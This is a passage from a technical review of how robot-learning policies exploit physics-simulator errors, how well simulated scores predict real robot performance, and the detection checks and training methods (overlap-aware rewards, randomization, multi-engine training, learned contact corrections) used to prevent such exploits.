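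Kadian and colleagues then tested the same policies with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlations were highest with sliding off and no movement error, rising to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5. The competition settings also had no movement error, so the whole change came from turning sliding off. Going by the published averages, the mean simulated SPL fell from 0.67 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 on the robot.

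Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 for the original correlation of 0.603, and from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the final 0.875. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best settings and reported the result on the same nine policies, which tends to inflate the final correlation.

Turning sliding off also hurt policies that had never trained with it, so the results don't show that learned cheating caused all of the damage. In a second set of simulated tests, on scans of homes and other buildings, the three of the nine policies that had trained with sliding fell from an average SPL of 0.61 to 0.34 when it was turned off. The other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46, presumably because sliding had kept them from getting stuck.

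Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. In their lab, however, the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, slightly better than the other six, which averaged 0.55. The two groups also differed in the movement error used in training, and a single room with a few boxes may have offered few chances to exploit sliding. The study is good evidence that one collision setting can distort a ranking of policies, but weaker evidence about how badly exploiting that setting hurts a real robot's performance. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), a later navigation study, disabled sliding for this reason and notes that many simulators enable it by default.

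### Grading policies trained on real robots

Later work on robot arms reports much better predictions, but for policies that had little or no opportunity to exploit the simulator. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot-arm set-ups. They used it to grade policies that had learned from recordings of real robots and had never earned a reward in SIMPLER.

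Besides the Pearson correlation, Li and colleagues use a measure of ranking errors called the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Zero is a perfect score, and mixing up two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises the score only slightly.

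One task was to pick up an empty Coke can. The three best policies succeeded in 92, 91 and 85 percent of real attempts. In SIMPLER, they scored 71, 79 and 86 percent, the reverse order. The correlation over six policies was still 0.976, because two of the others failed most of the time in both settings. The MMRV was only 0.031, because the three misordered policies differed by at most 7 points on the real robot. A simulated score this accurate can separate good policies from bad ones, but it can't identify the best of several good ones.

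Contact settings made little difference to the rankings. Li and colleagues varied the mass of the can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction coefficient of the gripper from 0.25 to 2. The correlation stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, although the success rates of individual policies changed by up to 15 percent. For a task with drawers, they varied the friction in the cabinet's joints by a factor of 16, and the correlation stayed above 0.9. The arm's control settings mattered more. Moving the stiffness and damping of its joints away from the values fitted to real recordings raised the MMRV on the can task from 0.031 to as much as 0.100.

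These tests demanded little of the contact physics. Even the heaviest can weighs 0.8 N, so at the lowest friction setting each of two fingers needs to squeeze with only 1.6 N, which is little for a robot gripper. The tests of individual settings also did not cover contact softness, the timestep or the number of solver passes.

Changing the simulator can cut a policy's success rate in half and evidently still preserve the ranking of policies. Li and colleagues repeated the can task in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim with five of the policies, averaging over varied backgrounds and lighting. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was again high, at 0.973. But one policy that succeeded in 85 percent of real attempts scored 41 percent in Isaac Sim and 90 percent in SAPIEN, SIMPLER's usual simulator, under the same kind of averaging. Differences in the rendered images may account for some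 of the gap between the two simulators.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned video scans of real rooms into simulated test scenes in Isaac Sim and left the simulator's contact settings at their defaults. They compared 50 simulated attempts per policy with 20 real ones in each of six scenes. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Nearly all the same policies scored between 90 and 95 percent in Libero, a popular simulated benchmark whose scenes don't copy real ones, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

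Jain and colleagues conclude that images were the main source of error. Showing a policy simulated images while the real robot moved lowered performance by about 25 percent, but combining simulated dynamics with real images did not lower it. However, the simulated dynamics in that test covered only the arm. The real arm copied the joint positions reached in simulation, and its real fingers touched real objects, so the test can't show whether simulated grip is accurate. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes leave out soft objects and complex contact.

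*Making the grasp honest* (2026), a set of engineering notes on a MuJoCo model of a low-cost arm, distinguishes an imprecise friction coefficient from a contact that is qualitatively wrong. In that model, the approximate collision shapes for a toy boat extended up to about 4 mm beyond its visible surface. The gripper's friction settings also overrode the boat's, so the boat spun in the jaws. SIMPLER's results can't show that such faults are harmless, because its tasks put little twisting load on the grip.

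High correlations like these may not hold once a policy trained in the simulator is included. Suppose a seventh policy were added to SIMPLER's six on the can task, and it exploited the simulator's physics to score 95 percent in simulation but scored only 20 percent on the robot. The correlation would fall from 0.98 to about 0.54. PolaRiS is slightly closer to this case, because Jain and colleagues briefly trained their policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations. But people performed those demonstrations by remote control, so the policies were not rewarded for finding errors in the physics.

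### What papers on robot hands leave out

Contact errors should matter most for robot hands, but the published scores for them are difficult to check. Of the 113 robot-hand methods in Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey, the number of trials behind a reported success rate is given for only 70. A success criterion is given for 98, but no two criteria are the same. Chance can greatly affect a success rate based on few trials. With 16 successes in 20 attempts, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent.

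Papers often omit simulator settings too. For 19 of the 47 methods with a named GPU simulator, they don't give the number of robots simulated in parallel. None of the papers that introduced the simulators gives a default timestep, though three give one for a particular experiment. The number of solver passes is available for only four simulators. The Isaac Lab paper gives neither the timestep nor the number of solver passes for any task. Without these numbers, a reader can't work out whether the simulator could have created energy or left a heavy load unsupported.

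No surveyed paper measured penetration while a trained policy was moving the hand. One paper limits penetration in the planned motion to a tolerance of 1 mm, but doesn't measure it again once the policy carries out the plan. Another presents its policy's tolerance of severe penetration in the motions it copies as a sign of robustness. Of 21 methods for turning an object in the hand, three reward some quality of the contact between hand and object, and none penalises penetration. Penetration is not difficult to measure. NVIDIA's published code for assembly tasks already computes it and reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre.

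Even a printed setting may be unreliable. For eight methods, Abuelsamen found a value or reward term in the released code that differed from the paper. One paper describes random pushes on the object during training, but the released configuration sets their force to zero. These counts come from one researcher's reading of the papers, and Abuelsamen cautions that he would have counted any value he missed as unreported, so the true reporting rates may be somewhat higher.

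### Checks that need no robot

Anyone who can run the simulator can look for exploits directly. Crashes and resets are the quickest things to count. If 20 of 100 test episodes crash and the policy succeeds in 72 of the other 80, dropping the crashed episodes raises its success rate from 72 to 90 percent. The count should include MuJoCo's warnings, since its automatic reset can make a crash look like an ordinary step. A policy with no crashes may still be exploiting the physics, because a block can leave a table at 2.6 m/s without any numerical failure.

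The greatest penetration and the greatest contact force are also easy to log, but the log has to cover every physics step. If a policy acts every 20 ms and an overlap lasts 4 ms, a log that records once per action will catch the overlap only one time in five. Peak forces are hard to compare between timesteps, so it is better to compare impulses. An engine that stops a 0.1 kg block from 1 m/s within a single step applies 50 N at a timestep of 2 ms and 500 N at 0.2 ms, but the impulse is 0.1 newton-seconds in both cases. Neither log will show contacts that the engine never computes, such as those between two fingers whose collisions a user has switched off, or reveal that a policy is gripping a mug handle whose hole is filled in the collision model.

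The energy account described earlier compares the energy gained with the work of the motors. A total for the whole robot can hide a small launch, though, because friction and joint damping remove energy at the same time. The work of each contact is more informative. In the simple time-stepping engine from the first section, it is

W = Σ λ · (v + v⁺) / 2

where the sum runs over the timesteps, λ is the contact impulse, and v and v⁺ are the relative velocities at the contact point before and after each step. For the block launched at 2.6 m/s, this gives 0.36 × (−1 + 2.6)/2 = 0.288 joules, which is exactly the energy it gained. A passive surface can't have a positive total between first touch and separation.

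Exploits that don't create energy will pass this test. For example, excess friction lets a hand hold an object it should drop, and a thin wall may let an object through. The test would also have missed the box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment, because it counts the force that carried the agents as work they did.

Watching the highest-scoring episodes can reveal exploits that nobody thought to measure. With 10,000 test episodes of ten seconds each, the top 1 percent takes about 17 minutes to watch. Reviewers should also watch a random sample, since a policy that uses an exploit in every episode will look the same in its top episodes as in the rest. They will probably still miss an exploit that looks like ordinary skill. Comparing scores with known limits also helps. A path shorter than the shortest open route, as in Habitat, can't be genuine.

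A researcher can also change the solver, for example by allowing more iterations or replacing a friction pyramid with a round cone. If the score drops sharply, the policy depends on something in the old solver. A steady score is less informative, because both solvers may use the same collision shapes and excessive friction. Moving to another engine changes more of the physics but has the same weakness, as the sim-to-sim studies showed.

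Finally, the researcher can shorten the timestep to a half or a tenth of its length while keeping the interval between the policy's decisions the same. They can then replay the recorded commands, which isolates the effect of the physics, or rerun the policy, which lets it react to what happens. A launch caused by too long a timestep should shrink in both cases. Artifacts that hardly depend on the timestep will remain, including filled-in hollows and the slow slip in MuJoCo. A shorter timestep can also make a contact stiffer if MuJoCo's two-timestep rule had softened it to suit the longer step.

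### When a replay ends differently

Replays of motion with many contacts often diverge for innocent reasons. Suppose a ball bounces between fixed round pegs 10 cm apart, and ball and pegs all have a radius of 1 cm. If the ball arrives slightly to one side, by a distance δ, it meets the peg at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way. Its path then turns by an extra angle of 2δ divided by 2 cm. By the next peg, the error has grown to

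δ (1 + 2 × 10/2) = 11 δ

An error of one thousandth of a millimetre in the ball's position grows to about 1.5 cm after four bounces, enough to send the ball somewhere else. A real ball would be just as sensitive. Several fingers turning a cube can produce a similar chain of contacts, and changing the timestep can easily shift the first contact by more than a thousandth of a millimetre. A different outcome after such a change shows that the motion is sensitive, but it isn't evidence that the policy benefited from a simulation error.

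The choice of episodes can make this look worse than it is. If a researcher replays only successes, the outcome can change in only one direction. It is therefore necessary to replay failures as well, and to run a control in which the timestep stays the same and the object merely starts a tenth of a millimetre to one side. These invented results, for 100 successes and 100 failures of each policy, show two possible patterns:

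| Policy | Successes lost after the small shift | Successes lost at half the timestep | Failures that succeed at half the timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, no exploit | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| Dependent on the timestep | 5 | 80 | 4 |

For the first policy, halving the timestep changes about as many outcomes as a tiny shift does, with some successes becoming failures and some failures becoming successes. The second policy tolerates the shift but loses most of its successes when the timestep changes.

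Re-evaluation over many fresh episodes is less vulnerable to chaos, because the success rate can stay about the same even when individual outcomes change. With 500 episodes at each timestep and a success rate near 90 percent, chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than 4 percentage points. A fall from 90 to 50 percent would therefore be a real effect of the timestep, but it could have a cause other than an exploit. A walking policy tuned to how its simulated motors respond at 2 ms may stumble at 1 ms even if it never benefited from a simulator error. An exploit is the more likely explanation if the original episodes show an energy surplus or a deep overlap just before the reward, and both that anomaly and the reward disappear at the shorter timestep.

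## Ways to prevent exploitation

Engineers can sometimes remove an exploit by changing an engine setting, such as by capping the speed at which overlapping bodies separate or using MuJoCo's discrete integrator. Neither setting helps with excess friction or a collision shape that fills in the hole in a mug's handle. Researchers have also changed the reward, varied the simulated physics and corrected the simulator with recordings of real contact.

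### Ignoring reward earned through overlap

*IndustReal* trained a simulated arm to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Its method, the simulation-aware policy update, reduces how much the policy learns from episodes in which the parts overlap.

The program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and works out where each one lies relative to the socket. For every point inside the socket's solid material, it calculates the distance to the nearest surface. The largest of these distances is the penetration d. If d exceeds 1 mm, the training algorithm ignores the episode's return. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

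w = 1 − tanh(d/ε)

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. With ε = 1 mm, for illustration, an overlap of 0.2 mm leaves 80 percent of the return and an overlap of 0.5 mm leaves 54 percent.

The 1 mm overlap filter is too loose on its own for a peg that is 0.5 mm narrower than its hole. A real peg of that size can go in at most 0.25 mm off centre. With 1 mm of overlap, a simulated peg can go in 1.25 mm off centre, and the policy would still get the full reward.

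The team compared four versions of training: no overlap check, the filter alone, the scaling alone, and both together. They tested each in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. With both measures, the success rate was between 84.9 and 87.6 percent, depending on how much overlap a trial could have and still count as a success. None of the other versions exceeded 40 percent.

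This is strong evidence that the update helps a policy learn to insert pegs, but it doesn't show that the baseline policies were exploiting overlap. If they had been, their success rate should have been high when the team counted every insertion and low when it counted only clean ones. Their success rate was below 40 percent in both cases. On the real robot, the full system completed 100 of 120 insertions of pegs, gears and electrical plugs. The team didn't repeat the four-way comparison there, so the update's contribution to transfer is unknown.

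The overlap check needs accurate models of both parts, and it can't detect excess friction. The alignment reward is computed at every timestep, but the overlap check is described as running each episode. If it tests only one moment, it will miss an overlap that has already ended.

Scaling also backfires when returns are negative, because multiplying a return of −100 by 0.5 raises it to −50, so the policy would improve its score by overlapping. IndustReal's main insertion reward, the negative logarithm of a distance, is positive below one metre if the distance is in metres.

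### Penalties and early termination

Designers commonly penalise large actions and sudden changes from one action to the next, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. Some also penalise speed, acceleration or power. A penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, works similarly. These penalties discourage the fast jabs and twitches that trigger many artifacts, but a policy can still press an object slowly into a table.

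A penalty on contact force covers slow pressing too, but its size is hard to choose. If a launch earns 50 extra points and incurs 10 in penalties, the policy still gains 40. A large penalty can stop the robot from touching anything. Suppose holding an object earns 1 point per second and the penalty is 0.15 points per second for each newton of squeeze. The 0.5 kg object from the earlier grip example needs 4.9 N from each of two fingers. The penalty is 1.47 points per second, which exceeds the reward, so the best policy leaves the object on the table.

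Penalising only force above a limit avoids this. A limit of 20 N would allow the grip and still penalise the launch of the 0.1 kg block, which took 180 N. The designer has to choose the limit again whenever the timestep changes, because peak forces depend on the timestep.

Designers can also end an episode when something impossible happens, as Frizza did when his robot arm intersected itself. The policy then loses its remaining rewards, which deters it only if those rewards are positive. If the policy instead loses 1 point per step until it finishes the task, it loses 150 points in a full episode of 150 steps, but only 10 if the episode ends after 10 steps. The policy would learn to intersect itself as soon as possible, unless the designer added a final penalty of more than 140 points.

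If the reward is for the block's greatest height, a policy that launches the block has already earned it by the time the episode ends, so the designer also needs to cancel the reward. The overlap limit must allow for normal soft contact. The 50 g cube pressed with 20 N sank 8.2 mm, so a 1 mm limit would end the episode during many ordinary grasps of light objects.

Restricting the robot to slow movements is simpler. Halving the top speed halves how deep one body can sink into another before the engine detects the contact. Aljalbout and colleagues describe work in which slow, nearly static motion made manipulation transfer more reliably. But the restriction rules out throwing, running and other skills that need speed.

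### Noise that makes an artifact unreliable

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a way to evolve robot controllers in crude simulations. The designer decides which features of the simulation the behaviour should depend on, such as the distance to a wall. All other features are by-products of the implementation. The simulator changes these by-products at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on one of them can't score well consistently. It also varies the intended features slightly, so the controller has to tolerate small errors in them.

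For the launched block, the designer could treat the engine's response to deep overlap as a by-product of the simulator and vary it between episodes. The table might throw the block upwards in one episode, push it sideways in another, and hold it still in a third.

Making the launch unreliable may not stop a policy that maximises its average return from using it. If one attempt in five succeeds and earns 50 extra points, with no penalty for failure, the launch still gains 10 points on average. If each failure loses 20 points, the average falls to −6 and lifting becomes the better choice. Jakobi set a stricter requirement, that controllers perform well reliably.

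In one of Jakobi's experiments, a robot suspended from a gantry had to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. He reported that the controllers that scored reliably in simulation were also extremely robust on the real robot, despite very noisy conditions. The task tested vision rather than contact, so the result supports the general method but not its use against launches.

Varying a simulator's artifacts between trials can save computing time, because the artifacts don't need to be realistic. However, the designer has to identify them in advance, and an artifact that nobody suspected will stay the same in every trial. A policy can also come to depend on the noise. For example, random shaking might free a simulated peg that would stay jammed in a real hole. The suggestions collected in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* therefore include basing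 the simulation on measurements from the robot and calibrating it on the robot, as well as adding noise to sensors and motors.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies a similar idea to the simulator's physical parameters. Each episode uses different values, drawn from ranges that the designer hopes include the real ones. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) cites policies' tendency to exploit simulator quirks as a reason for doing this. Training maximises the policy's average return over these values, E[J(θ, ξ)] in the earlier notation. Behaviour that works only with one value of friction or mass usually lowers this average.

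The timestep can vary too. Suppose the 0.1 kg block from earlier always reaches the stiff surface at 1 m/s, exactly at the start of a step:

| Timestep | Speed after contact | Height reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.08 m/s | 6 cm |
| 1.5 ms | 1.03 m/s | 5 cm |
| 2 ms | 2.60 m/s | 34 cm |

If the reward is for greatest height, a launch earns more than a 20 cm lift at a fixed timestep of 2 ms. If each of the three timesteps is equally likely, the launch averages only 15 cm, so the lift scores higher. The shorter timesteps take more computation.

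Randomizing stiffness and mass would disrupt this launch in a similar way, because the exit speed depends on both. Randomizing friction would affect a policy that relies on excessive grip, but only if the range extends down to the real value. The friction of the cardboard box that slipped in Dai and colleagues' experiments may have been outside their range.

Randomizing physics parameters over wide ranges makes a policy cautious. To hold the 0.5 kg object at every friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1, each finger must squeeze with 8.2 N, although 4.9 N is enough at the real value of 0.5. The extra force might crush a fruit or a paper cup. IndustReal did not randomize the dynamics because the robot and parts were already well known, and it warns that doing so can take substantial training time and may make the policy less precise.

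Some methods choose the ranges automatically. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one that widens them as the policy succeeds and another that estimates them from recordings of the real robot. In a related approach, a second policy learns to disturb the first in ways that make it fail. These disturbances may be harder to cope with than random ones.

None of this helps against an artifact that is present at every setting, as in the earlier case where every simulated table launches the block. If the artifact adds the same bonus A(θ) to the correct return J₀ whatever the random parameters, the average is

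E[J(θ, ξ)] = E[J₀(θ, ξ)] + A(θ)

Randomizing physical parameters such as friction and mass doesn't remove the advantage a policy gets from a contact artifact. A friction pyramid gives extra grip along its diagonal whether the friction coefficient is 0.3 or 1, and a mug whose collision shape fills in the handle stays easy to pinch when its mass is varied.

*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes each randomized environment as a noisy sample of an existing simulator. If the simulator's contact rule is wrong, every sample will contain the error. Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection for manipulation in *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, arguing that randomization often sacrifices accuracy for robustness and still fails to reproduce the abrupt changes when surfaces touch.

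### Training in several engines

A policy trained in several engines at once has to cope with different contact rules as well as different parameters. *PolySim* (2025) tested this with a simulated humanoid that had to follow a recorded movement. These are the results in MuJoCo, which none of the listed policies had trained in:

| Training | Success in MuJoCo | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, randomized parameters | 10% | 296 |
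| Isaac Sim, randomized parameters | 10% | 273 |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 10% | 178 |
| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 100% | 199 |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, which may explain why combining them didn't raise the success rate. Genesis was the first simulator added with a different engine, but it shares some contact options with MuJoCo, so part of the increase in success rate may reflect that similarity rather than general robustness. The table covers only one movement.

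PolySim's policies also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. Policies from every simulator combination tested on the robot succeeded, so the test can't show which combination transfers best.

The engines ran in parallel, and each round of training took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer than it would have with the slowest engine alone. But engineers have to build and maintain a matching robot model for every engine.

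When a policy is trained in several physics engines, an exploit that works in only one of them loses much of its value, but the policy will keep it if it doesn't hurt performance in the others. A policy with memory might learn to identify the engine, for instance by how far an object sinks when pressed, and use a different exploit in each. Artifacts that the engines share will remain, as in sim-to-sim tests.

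### Rewarding the contacts in a demonstration

A recording of a real robot can show which contacts a task requires. *ConCent* (Kim, Saito et al., 2026) used a single demonstration to train a robot arm to insert a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole in a toy shape sorter. The paper gives the clearance as about 2 mm per side, but these dimensions leave only 1 mm per side when the block is centred.

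The simulated objects are groups of small spheres. A search program replays the demonstrated commands and moves the spheres near the contacts until the simulated block's motion matches the recording more closely. Another replay then records which parts touch at each stage. During training, the policy earns reward for bringing those parts together. The reward depends on the pair of parts that is furthest apart, so the policy can't earn it by closing only one contact.

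Kim and colleagues compared four versions of the insertion policy on the real robot, using the same 20 starting positions:

| Shapes fitted to the demonstration | Reward for demonstrated contacts | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 16 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 10 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 4 of 20 |
| No | No | 6 of 20 |

Fitting the shapes clearly helped. The contact reward made no clear difference without the fitted shapes. With them, successes rose from 10 to 16 when the reward was added, but there were so few attempts that this could be due to chance.

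Fitting the simulator reduced its average error in the block's position from 13.1 mm to 9.1 mm, which is still several times the clearance. Kim and colleagues argue that reproducing the contacts that matter is more important than matching all of the physics, and their results fit that view. They also say that their reward prevents the policy from exploiting unrealistic contacts, but the real-world success rates don't show whether the other versions failed because their policies exploited such contacts.

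The method has a shortcut that could create a new exploit. Of the 512 spheres, only the 78 that touched something in the demonstration produce contact forces during training. Passing through the others incurs a penalty, and going too deep ends the episode. A policy might learn to cut through a corner that would stop a real block, incurring only a small penalty. But the shortcut avoids another artifact. With all 512 spheres active and at least 512 robots in parallel, the simulator ran out of room for contacts and dropped some, and training failed in all three runs.

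Staying close to one demonstration also keeps the policy from finding a better technique. The experiment covered one rigid object and one task, and every new task would need its own recorded demonstration.

### Correcting the simulator with real contact

Researchers can also use recordings to correct the simulator itself. In the CLASH method of He and colleagues, the small neural network described earlier computes the collisions between two objects, and MuJoCo still handles the rest of the physics.

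The network first learns from 100,000 simulated collisions to predict the velocities after a collision, given the velocities before it and the friction and damping settings. The researchers then record ten real impacts and adjust the friction and damping inputs until the predictions match the recordings as well as possible. Finally, they make ten small changes to the network, few enough to keep it from memorising the ten impacts.

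For test impacts with a half-cylinder, 76 percent of the corrected network's predictions were within 10 percent of the measured result, compared with 64 percent of MuJoCo's and 42 percent of those from a network trained only on the ten real impacts.

He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one policy in MuJoCo and one in the corrected simulator. They tested each on a real arm, which had to push the half-cylinder along three routes with a series of strikes. The MuJoCo policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts on the easiest route, 2 on the second and 1 on the hardest, while the policy from the corrected simulator succeeded in 8, 5 and 5. The total rose from 7 to 18 out of 30, which is a large improvement, but all 30 attempts in each group apparently used the same trained policy, so a lucky training run could account for some of the difference. The MuJoCo policy may also have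 failed because of ordinary modelling errors rather than exploits.

Jing and colleagues replace more of the simulation with a neural network. One part predicts whether any fingertip of a robot hand will touch an object, and another uses that prediction to predict how the object will move. They train the network on thousands of simulated movements and then on real ones recorded with touch sensors.

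Jing and colleagues report a "task success rate" of 73.7 percent for one object and 64.7 percent for several, compared with 52.6 and 47.1 percent for a network trained only on real data. This rate is the share of predictions in which the object ended up within 5 cm of its real final position, not the share of tasks a robot completed. The percentages match 14 and 10 out of 19 for one object, and 11 and 8 out of 17 for several, so the tests may have been small. An error of 5 cm would be far too large for inserting a peg. They also caution that errors build up over long predictions, particularly when contacts change often.

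### Exploiting the correction

A learned correction can contain errors that favour some behaviours, and a policy can exploit them just as it can exploit errors in a contact solver. The ANYmal D policies described earlier exploited such errors in a simulator that was a neural network.

CLASH uses its network only for collisions, which limits the risk of exploitation but doesn't remove it. About a quarter of the network's predictions for the half-cylinder were off by more than 10 percent. A block that leaves a collision 10 percent too fast has 21 percent too much kinetic energy, and policy training will favour strikes that produce such errors if they help the block reach its target. The network was trained to reduce its average squared error, which doesn't rule out collisions that create energy. It was also trained only on impacts between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s, so its predictions for much faster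 strikes would be extrapolations.

Designers of learned simulators can restrict the policy to the speeds and angles in the training data, or reject predicted motions that create energy. *Dropout's Dream Land* extends domain randomization to these simulators by switching off random parts of the network, which produces many slightly different versions of the physics. A policy then gains less from exploiting an error in one version. It can still exploit an error that all the versions share, such as one caused by a lack of falls in the training data.

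Another option is to run the trained policy on the real robot, record where the network's predictions fail, correct the network and retrain the policy. The new recordings come from the situations the policy leads the robot into, so they are more useful for correcting the network than recordings of ordinary movements. However, each round takes robot time, and the next policy may exploit a different error.

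### Accuracy and training speed

More accurate physics removes artifacts instead of discouraging policies from using them, but it usually takes longer to compute. Cutting the timestep from 2 ms to 0.2 ms requires ten times as many physics steps. The ANYmal-C walking policy from the sim-to-sim test trained in 11 minutes, so with the shorter timestep it would train in less than two hours, even if physics took up all of the original training time. Under the same assumption, a week-long training run would take ten weeks.

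IndustReal ran its physics at 120 steps per second, the highest rate it considered practical. At that rate, a peg moving at 0.1 m/s travels 0.83 mm between updates, more than the clearance of its hole. Checking for overlap took much less computation than shortening the timestep enough to prevent it.

A more accurate simulation can also be faster. Searching for a good strike took 25 to 29 seconds on average with MuJoCo, depending on the block's shape, but 13 to 16 seconds with the CLASH network, which skips the detailed calculation of each collision. However, a separate network must first be trained for each pair of shapes.

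Engineers often add friction or damping to stabilize a simulation. This may keep contacts from launching objects, but it can also make the simulation less accurate. IndustReal reports that carefully removing such additions partly corrected its robot's positioning errors.

A compromise is to train mostly with the fast simulator and finish with the accurate one. If 10 percent of training uses a timestep ten times shorter, the number of physics steps rises by a factor of 1.9 instead of 10. However, a policy that has learned an exploit may no longer explore the intended behaviour, and the final stage may be too short for it to learn that behaviour.

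The simulator could instead apply the extra accuracy to the episodes with the highest returns, which are likely to include any exploits. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research in which a learned model that was most accurate near high-return behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. Rerunning the best 1 percent of episodes with a timestep ten times shorter would add 10 percent to the number of physics steps, and the training algorithm could ignore any return that disappeared in the rerun. Legitimate episodes can also diverge when rerun, so averaging five reruns from slightly different starting positions would be safer, but would raise the added steps to 50 percent.
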